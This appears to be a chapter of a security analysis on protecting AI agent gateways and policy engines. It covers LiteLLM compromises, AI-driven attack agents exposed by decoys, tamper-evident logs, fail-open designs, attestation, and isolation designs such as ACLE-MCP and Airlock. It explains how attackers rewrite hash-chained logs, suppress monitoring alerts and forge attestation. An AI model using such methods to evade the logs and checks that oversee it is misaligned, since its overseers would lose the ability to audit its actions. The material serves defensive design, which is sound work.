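Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that the attackers prioritized gateways that could hold keys for several providers, which fits the idea that centralizing credentials attracts thieves. Some of their methods were simple, such as trying default administrator passwords.

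Amazon learned about the campaign because the agents sent model requests to decoys that looked like ordinary services for reaching language models. The requests contained the agents' working memory, so the attackers revealed their plans by using a gateway that somebody else controlled.

A new gateway is likely to be attacked soon after it goes online. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports Amazon's figures for decoys that imitate AI software of all kinds. Half of them are now first attacked within 107 minutes of going online, compared with 19.5 hours two years ago. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The support company should set up the gateway's login and network restrictions before connecting it to the internet.

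Some intruders have no interest in the policy. KBI Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* includes a report by the security company Darktrace about a cloud machine named LiteLLM-Proxy, which showed signs of mining cryptocurrency in June 2026. The machine also had access to Amazon's service for running AI models.

The attackers in these cases targeted the machines and the keys on them, so a stricter email rule would have made no difference. None of them found a tool call that a correctly working policy engine wrongly allowed. The flaw that affected read-only accounts comes closest to a policy failure, because LiteLLM failed to enforce its own permissions, but those permissions governed who could administer the gateway, not what an agent could do through it. These events are evidence that A6 can fail, but we can learn little from them about how well policy engines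 judge calls.

### Why zero trust still relies on the policy engine

Zero trust designs rely on the policy engine's decisions instead of on the network. Rose and colleagues therefore call the policy engine and the policy administrator "the key components of the entire enterprise", and their standard describes several threats to both.

A person who can edit the policy engine's rules may make an unapproved change or a mistake. A compromised policy administrator component can open access that the rules would refuse. The standard asks organisations to monitor both components and to log and audit every change to their configuration. These measures help them find a bad change afterwards but don't prevent it.

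An attacker who can't take over the policy engine may still be able to block access to it. If nothing can connect without the engine's permission, an outage stops all the work that depends on it, whether the cause is an attack or a hosting provider's error. Rose and colleagues suggest running copies in several places. Each copy of the support company's gateway would need the mail password, though, which would give an attacker more places to steal it from.

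Somebody who logs in with Dana's stolen credentials can do whatever Dana may do, even when the policy engine works perfectly. A policy engine that tracks past behaviour may notice an unusual pattern. In the standard's example, an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day suddenly asks for more than 100. A compromised gateway could suppress such an alert, so the customer database should keep its own count of record requests.

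The standard also warns that an attacker can learn from stored policies which accounts are worth stealing. It raises a further risk with software agents that may help administer the policy engine. Such an agent may log in with a simple key where a person would need a second factor, and an attacker may be able to trick it into granting access.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, also recommends that organisations check identity and permission at a central policy decision point for every request. The guidance discusses compromised tools, agents and third-party components and advises against single points of failure, but it does not discuss what happens if an attacker takes over the decision point. It calls for attestation from agents, and a company could in principle require the same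 of its gateway.

### What can survive a compromise

A residual guarantee is a protection that still holds after a trusted component has failed. To get one, the company has to make some limit depend on something outside the gateway. The table shows what four such measures achieve in three situations.

| Measure | A thief has copied the gateway's passwords | An attacker controls the running gateway | One dishonest administrator can edit the policy |
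|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire after an hour | The copies soon stop working | Little help, because the gateway keeps receiving new ones | No help |
| A database account that can only read | The thief can read records but not change them | The same | A bad rule can't permit changes |
| A refund system that checks Dana's own signature | No refund without her signature | The same, but the attacker may mislead her | No refund without her signature |
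| Policy changes that need two people | No help, because the thief avoids the policy | No help, because the attacker can ignore the policy | A second person has to agree |

#### Credentials and backends

The LiteLLM theft shows why credentials should expire. The archive surfaced almost five months after the attack, when a one-hour credential would have been useless but a password that nobody had replaced might still have worked. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete. However, the gateway must prove its identity to get a new credential, and a thief who copies that proof can get one too. The service that issues credentials should therefore refuse requests from any machine other than the gateway.

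Limits on where and how fast a credential can be used also help. The Columbus Post article describes a case investigated by the internet company Cloudflare, in which attackers took an access token from a build system. The token worked from any network address and had no rate limit. Investigators saw about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any succeeded. At the support company, the mail server could accept the gateway's password only from the gateway's address and cap the number of messages per hour. A stolen password would then not work from elsewhere, and an attacker on the gateway could send no more messages than the cap allows.

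Backend checks still work after a compromise only if the gateway can't produce the evidence they require. If the gateway holds the key that signs permits for approved calls, whoever controls the gateway can issue a valid permit for any call. Controlling the gateway doesn't let an attacker forge Dana's signature, provided that her private key stays on her phone and the refund system verifies the signature itself. The attacker might still show her a false description of the refund, which the refund system could prevent by sending her the amount and the recipient directly.

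#### Policy changes

The standard by Rose and colleagues asks for a record of policy changes but not for a second person's approval. Suppose that five administrators can each change the email rule, and that each has an independent 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. The chance that an attacker gets at least one account is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

If a change needs two administrators, the attacker needs at least two accounts, and the chance falls to

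1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.1%

Requiring a second person to approve rule changes helps less if one deceptive email fools several administrators. It doesn't help at all if any administrator can log in to the gateway's machine and edit the rule there, so the company has to restrict that access as well. The company also needs an emergency procedure, because the second person may be asleep when a faulty rule starts blocking every email.

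#### Software releases

A signature on a release shows that the holder of a certain key signed that exact file. LiteLLM has signed its container images since version 1.83.0. The attackers in March stole the tokens for uploading packages. If LiteLLM had already been signing packages with a key stored elsewhere, customers who checked the signatures would have rejected the malicious ones. A key stored in the same build system might have been stolen too. A signature also can't show that the software is safe, since an attacker who changes it before the signing step gets a valid signature on a malicious file.

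The company can also wait before installing a new release. Even by the longest estimate, a one-day delay would have avoided both malicious versions. But when a release fixes a flaw, waiting leaves the company exposed to that flaw for longer. In March, LiteLLM advised customers to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. According to TechRadar, every version before 1.83.9 contained the flaws that Check Point later found. A customer who followed the advice and never updated again would have avoided the malicious versions but would still have those flaws. The company therefore needs somebody to review each release and shorten the wait for urgent fixes.

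#### Logs

Some gateways protect their logs with a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one. If eᵢ is the log's i-th entry and h₀ is a fixed starting value, each link combines the previous fingerprint with the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Suppose the log has 100 entries and entry 40 records an email to a stranger. If the attacker edits only that entry, its fingerprint no longer matches h₄₀, and anyone who checks the chain will notice. But H is public, so an attacker who can write to the whole log can calculate a new h₄₀, use it to calculate a new h₄₁, and continue to h₁₀₀. The checker can't detect the change, because every link in the new chain is correct and the check tests only whether the entries are consistent with one another.

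The rewritten chain ends in a different value of h₁₀₀. If the gateway had already sent the original value to a server that the attacker can't alter, which security engineers call anchoring, the two values would not match. The attacker can't get around this by choosing different entries that lead to the original h₁₀₀, because that would require two texts with the same fingerprint. Signing the entries with a key on the gateway would not replace anchoring, because the attacker has that key too.

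With an anchor every ten minutes, the attacker can rewrite only the entries logged since the last anchor without being detected. The company can use the anchor to prove that somebody changed an earlier entry, but not to restore it, so it should also copy the entries themselves to the other server.

Anchoring preserves what the gateway wrote, whether or not it was true. An attacker who takes over the gateway can keep an email from ever being logged, and the anchors will match the incomplete log. The company could find the missing email by comparing the gateway's log with the mail server's own delivery records, as long as the gateway's credential can't be used to change those records. The six agencies likewise recommend using several independent monitoring systems and comparing their results.

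### When the gateway stops working

If the policy engine crashes or can't be reached, a gateway that fails closed refuses incoming calls, and one that fails open lets them through. Failing open keeps the support agent working during an outage, but it also lets an attacker who can overload the policy engine get around the rules and send any email. If the gateway failed closed, the same attack would only interrupt the service.

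Failing open can also go unnoticed, because everything seems to work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a March 2026 case involving a login check rather than a policy gateway. A researcher had put a dashboard for running agents online behind a Google login. A flaw in the dashboard silently turned the login off, and attackers stole a key for METR's account with a model developer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that the dashboard was open for several days and that the thieves used $600,000 in credits, which the developer had given METR for free. If the fault had locked everyone out, the researcher would probably have noticed the same day.

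If the gateway fails closed, an attacker who can overload it can stop the company from answering customers. For some agents, a refusal is also dangerous. If an agent's job is to freeze stolen bank cards, a gateway that refuses every call leaves the cards usable. The owner of such an agent might let it keep freezing cards without the policy engine and refuse all its other actions.

The six agencies recommend that systems fail safe by default, with agents stopping and referring uncertain cases to people. But they also recommend that agents keep some functions when others fail. For example, the support agent could keep drafting replies from tickets it has already read, while the gateway holds the emails until the policy engine is working again.

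Another middle option is to reuse recent permission decisions during an outage. The agencies' guidance illustrates the risk with a support-ticket agent that relies on stored decisions. After an attacker compromises a scheduling component connected to the agent, the agent can use sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then reaches the billing and refund agents. If the support company stores decisions at all, it should probably keep them for only a few minutes and use them only for low-risk reads.

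Keeping the mail password only in the gateway also stops the agent from sending email during an outage. If the gateway only returns a verdict, the agent's software has to treat a missing answer as a refusal. The company can check this by switching off the policy engine in a test system and having the agent try to send an email.

Failing closed does nothing against an attacker who has taken over the gateway, because the gateway can keep answering normally. To stop it, the company has to revoke the gateway's credentials at the mail server and the database, using an administrator account the gateway has never held.

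## Can hardware isolation and attestation replace the assumption?

Suppose the support company rents the gateway's machine from a cloud provider. The provider's hypervisor can normally read everything in the gateway's memory, including the mail password, so A6 covers software and administrators that the company knows nothing about. Some processors can shut them out with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware protects from the rest of the machine. A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts. This should prevent the computer's owner and the host operating system from reading that memory.

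The company still has to check whether the provider used one. A dishonest host could start the gateway in an ordinary virtual machine, or start an altered copy of it, and wait for someone to send the password. Attestation should let the company detect either substitution.

### How attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet engineering document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, names the parties. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier judges the evidence, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide what the attester may have. In the example, the gateway's machine is the attester, and the relying party is a small service that holds the mail password. The company runs the verifier itself.

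1. As the machine starts, each piece of software measures the next one before running it. A measurement is a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that protects a log. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, which measures the operating system's kernel, which can measure the gateway. No program can change the measurement of itself.
2. The verifier sends a new nonce as a challenge.
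3. The hardware signs the measurements and the nonce with a secret key that should never leave it. The manufacturer vouches for that key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with its reference values, the fingerprints of software that the company has approved.
5. If everything matches, the service releases the mail password to the gateway.

Write m for the measurements, n for the nonce, K for the hardware's key and R for the set of approved measurements. The evidence is

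E = Sign_K(m, n)

and the verifier accepts it if the signature is valid, n is the number it has just sent, and m ∈ R. Without the nonce, a dishonest host could replay evidence that a genuine gateway produced last week.

### What a valid result shows

As long as K is still secret, a valid result shows which code the machine loaded and on which kind of hardware. This could have helped against the malicious LiteLLM releases. If somebody at the company reviewed each build before adding its measurement to R, a gateway built from a malicious release would have produced a measurement not in R and received no password. If the company approved every new build automatically, it would have approved the malicious one too.

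Code can pass attestation and still contain flaws. The LiteLLM versions in which Check Point found flaws were genuine releases, so their measurements would have matched the expected values.

Attestation also does not show that the gateway remains uncompromised. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that it may sign values long after collecting them. The nonce proves that the signature is recent, but the measurement may date from when the machine started. An attacker who has since taken over the running gateway may have left that measurement unchanged.

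The measurement may also not cover the policy. If the gateway reads its email rule from a file after starting, a measurement of its code is the same whatever the file contains. If the designer has the machine measure the policy too, the verifier learns which rule the gateway loaded, but A4, the assumption that the rule matches its owner's intent, remains as uncertain as before.

Attestation also adds to the trusted computing base (TCB). Anyone who can add a measurement to R can give software of their choice access to the mail password. The company also relies on the manufacturer, because anyone who steals attestation keys from the factory can forge evidence.

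### Leases for remote tools

The age of a measurement matters more when another company runs the tool. Suppose the support company's ticket system is a remote MCP service. The agent's software uses OAuth, a common standard for delegated access, to prove that it may use the service. But Ding, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ACLE-MCP* that OAuth does not establish which program will carry out a later call. In their example, an agent has permission to update ticket T-17. Before the call arrives, the provider may roll its server back to an older version with a known flaw, or route the request through an undeclared proxy.

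ACLE-MCP closes this gap with a lease, a short-lived permission for one bounded call. The agent's side first writes down the call's limits, such as the tool, the ticket and the permitted arguments. A verifier then appraises the program that will serve the call. If it passes, a lease issuer signs a lease that names the program, the caller's key and the limits. A gate on the provider's side checks the lease just before the tool runs. The property that Ding and colleagues want is

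Allow ⟹ OAuth valid and program recently appraised and call within limits

The limits come from two policies. The agent's side decides what its user has authorized, while the provider decides which versions of its software are acceptable, how old an appraisal may be, and which further services a call may reach. The lease permits only what both policies allow. If the agent's side allows the ticket system to pass data to a search service and a backup service, and the provider allows only the backup service, the lease covers only the latter. If the policies conflict or a policy version is missing, the issuer refuses the lease.

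The maximum appraisal age that the gate accepts strongly affects how many attacks it blocks. Ding and colleagues simulated attacks between appraisal and call, and varied this limit. The gate blocked all of the attacks with a limit of 50 milliseconds, 60% with 500 milliseconds, and none with five seconds. The exact percentages depend on the delays in the test, but a check made only when the agent connects would leave an even longer gap between appraisal and call.

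A second test covered six kinds of misuse, such as calling the wrong tool or carrying out steps in the wrong order. The full design blocked all six, and attestation at connection time blocked none. A version without attestation blocked five by checking each call against its limits and the order of earlier steps, so most of the protection in that test came from checking the call. Attestation made a clearer difference in another test, where removing the appraisal and the check on which program was running let through 30 of 190 attacks. Those 30 used a compromised or substituted program, or one that did not match the lease.

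With the full design, 95% of normal calls finished within 15.34 milliseconds, up 25.7% from 12.20 milliseconds. The main experiments simulated the attestation, so this increase excludes the time that real hardware would need. They also can't show whether real attestation evidence would be accurate.

ACLE-MCP requires trust in the verifier, the lease issuer, the code that writes the limits and the provider's gate. If the provider has another route to the tool, the guarantee does not cover calls that use that route. The design therefore still depends on A1, but at the provider, where the support company can't check for other routes itself. Prompt injection is also out of scope. If an injected instruction makes the agent propose a harmful update and the agent's side accepts it as authorized, the design ensures only that the right program carries it out.

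### Separate confidential machines for agent and gateway

Hardware isolation can also protect the gateway from the agent. An earlier arrangement put the two in separate virtual machines but still depended on a trusted host. If the company moved both into one confidential virtual machine, it would shut out the host, but an agent that took over the machine's kernel could reach the gateway. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each its own confidential virtual machine.

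The first machine holds the agent and its tools. The second holds the credentials, the audit service, and the supervisor, which acts as the gateway and policy engine. The agent's machine has no usable network card or disk. It has one channel for network connections and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor's machine. As in Kodathala's design, the agent holds only placeholders for the real credentials.

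Firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware's isolation features, enforces this arrangement. Each machine has a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. Once the firmware has accepted both policies, it lets the two machines share memory with each other and stops the agent's machine from sharing any with the host. Nobody can change the policies afterwards, and the attestation evidence includes them. This evidence shows that the agent's machine shares memory only with the supervisor's, so a verifier can check part of A1 as well as the supervisor's code.

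#### What Airlock trusts and excludes

The TCB consists of the hardware, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a Linux kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues also trust the user to choose the intended policies. They exclude the agent, the kernel beneath it, the host's operating system and the hypervisor, and assume that all of these may be malicious and work together. Excluding them makes the TCB much smaller, but a Linux kernel is still far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that a checker be small enough to analyse completely.

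Physical attacks, hardware or firmware flaws, denial of service, and misuse of services permitted by the policy are out of scope. Some hidden channels also remain. For instance, an agent that cooperates with the host could encode data in the timing of its requests to simulated devices.

Airlock's own rules cover files, network destinations and types of web request. They don't check whether an email address belongs to the customer on a ticket, so the support company would have to add its connector and email rule to the supervisor's machine. A mistake in either would do as much damage there as anywhere else.

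#### If the supervisor falls

If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the policy no longer restrains anything and the credentials are exposed. Log entries made after the takeover are unreliable, but earlier ones survive because Airlock anchors the log in an outside ledger that accepts only additions. It normally does this every two seconds, and it holds each new encrypted web connection until the ledger has recorded it. The attacker can therefore hide at most the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups before the takeover.

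A separate guarantee still holds if A1 fails. An agent that reaches the network without going through the supervisor has none of the user's credentials.

#### What it costs

When Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype, no commercial processor had the Arm features it needed. They used an emulator to check that the prototype worked, and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the missing features in software, so the measurements only approximate its speed on the target hardware. The experiments did not test whether an agent could break out.

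| Measurement | Change with Airlock |
|---|---|
| Data rate between agent and supervisor | 51–70% lower |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 12% faster |
| Most file operations | At most 14% slower |
| Small writes that must reach the disk at once | 2.5 times the delay |
| Complete agent tasks, without the outside ledger | 7% longer |
| Complete agent tasks, with the ledger | A further 4% longer |

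The last two rows come from 12 tasks that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol repeated six times in each arrangement. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds without the ledger. Work on the machine itself took a third longer, but the agent spent more than 70% of its time waiting for the model. The lower data rate would probably not matter for the support agent, because its emails are small. It would matter more for an agent that moves large files.

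### Attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025, before Airlock appeared, researchers published three physical attacks of the kind it excludes. Each used an interposer, a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The attacks affected Intel's SGX, which protects part of a program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which support confidential virtual machines.

| Attack | Products | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
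|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under 50 euros | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestation evidence |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with the newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from Intel machines; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

The cost figures come from KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in the first attack; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; and *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). Earlier estimates for such equipment were around $170,000.

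Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a choice manufacturers made to protect much larger memories. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always has the same encrypted form. Someone who watches the memory can recognise repeated values and learn from them. Intel told the researchers that it can't fix this on existing processors with an update.

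Anyone with a stolen attestation key (K in the formula above) can sign any measurements with any nonce, and the verifier cannot distinguish the result from a genuine attestation. Chuang and colleagues used a key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. They also passed the check for Nvidia's confidential computing on graphics processors while running the work unprotected, by presenting another computer's evidence as their own.

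If the support company's password service accepts evidence from any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could take the key from their own machine, claim to be running the approved gateway, and receive the mail password without touching the company's server. The company can prevent this by accepting evidence only from the processors that run its gateway.

#### The manufacturers' reply

Intel replied that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and it did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel takes the same position on the attack of that name. AMD planned no remedy for Battering RAM (AMD, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm also said the technology Airlock uses does not cover physical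 access.

The manufacturers had published these limits beforehand, and they sometimes fix attacks that they exclude. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD offers updates against another attack that needs physical access, although it considers that attack out of scope too. Intel also says some newer processors have a memory mode that gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

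Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat such hardware is supposed to address. Customers may well expect that protection. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) describes exaggerated promises and misconceptions from large and small companies that use the technology.

#### Attacks without physical access

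Some attacks need only software. *Fabricked* (2026) describes how a malicious cloud host could interfere with an AMD machine's start-up and then forge attestation reports for SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* adds that the attack succeeded every time and gave the host access to protected memory. A confidential virtual machine is supposed to keep out a malicious host, so the protection itself failed. The paper outlines two remedies.

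AMD's *SNPeek* lists a set of software side channels as out of scope, even though a malicious hypervisor could use them. The company using the gateway therefore has to read AMD's threat model as closely as the gateway's.

### Who can accept the exclusion?

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the people who have physical access to the machine are not the ones the design must stop. Three cases differ in this respect.

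In the first case, the support company rents a confidential virtual machine in a large data centre. A customer who writes malicious tickets can't physically reach the server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards and biometric locks at Google's data centres and comparable protection at Amazon's and Microsoft's. The remaining risk comes from insiders. KU Leuven's researchers mention maintenance staff and government surveillance, and say Battering RAM leaves no trace. TEE.fail also requires control of the machine's operating system, so a technician with only physical access couldn't carry it out alone. Most companies can probably accept this risk, but they still depend on the provider to guard the building.

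In the second case, the company keeps the gateway in its own office to protect its own data. It has no reason to attack itself, and Birkholz and colleagues note that a device on one's own premises may deserve more trust than one somebody else owns. The exclusion is acceptable here too, if the company knows about it. But an office cupboard is easier to get into than a data centre, and a company that has bought "confidential" hardware may see no need to lock the cupboard.

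The third case differs because someone other than the owner relies on the machine. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use attestation to verify that an agent is acting under a known policy. Similarly, a bank might accept refund requests from the support company only if an attested gateway enforces a limit. The bank wants protection against a dishonest support company, which owns the machine, controls its operating system and can work on it for as long as it likes. The exclusion removes this main attacker from the threat model, so the bank shouldn't rely on the attestation evidence alone.

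Some blockchain networks already let strangers' machines join once they pass attestation. Chuang and colleagues examined such networks and showed that a dishonest operator on one of them, BuilderNet, could extract secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's transactions without anyone detecting it.

Ordinary attestation does not show which of the three cases applies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that evidence from a Google confidential virtual machine using Intel TDX included no signature from Google about where the machine was. The same published firmware, run at home, could produce evidence that looked the same. Microsoft's evidence does include such a signature, but it is harder for outsiders to verify in other ways.

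Intel has published a method for an operator to sign a statement that it controls a particular processor, though the tools were not available at the time of publication. A signature from a large cloud provider would help the bank more than the support company's signature about its own machine, which would not help at all, because the cloud provider has little reason to help the support company cheat.

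### What the company still has to assume

The table compares an ordinary virtual machine with an attested confidential one, both in a cloud data centre.

| Risk to the gateway | Ordinary virtual machine | Attested confidential virtual machine | What the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host's software reads or changes its memory | Trust the hypervisor and everyone who administers it | Trust the processor and its firmware | The type of processor and the firmware version, but not whether they have unknown flaws |
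| Somebody substitutes other software | Trust whoever starts the machine | Compare measurements before releasing passwords | The code loaded at the start |
| Somebody tampers with the hardware | Trust the data centre | Trust the data centre | Sometimes who operates the machine, but not whether anyone has opened it |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in the gateway | Trust the gateway's code | Trust the gateway's code | That the version is one the company has reviewed |
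| The connector or the email rule is wrong | Trust their authors | Trust their authors | Which version the gateway loaded, if the measurement covers it |

Most of the gain is in the first two rows. The company assumes that a particular processor works as designed and that nobody has tampered with it, instead of assuming that nobody who runs the host will interfere. This assumption is narrower, and the company can check part of it each time the gateway asks for a password.

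Whether the exchange is worth the effort depends on which attackers the company is worried about. The attacks on LiteLLM gateways came through a poisoned release, software flaws and machines exposed to the internet, and none of the reports attributed them to a cloud provider. Against such attacks, the most useful part of attestation is probably the rule that new software receives no passwords until somebody has approved its measurement.
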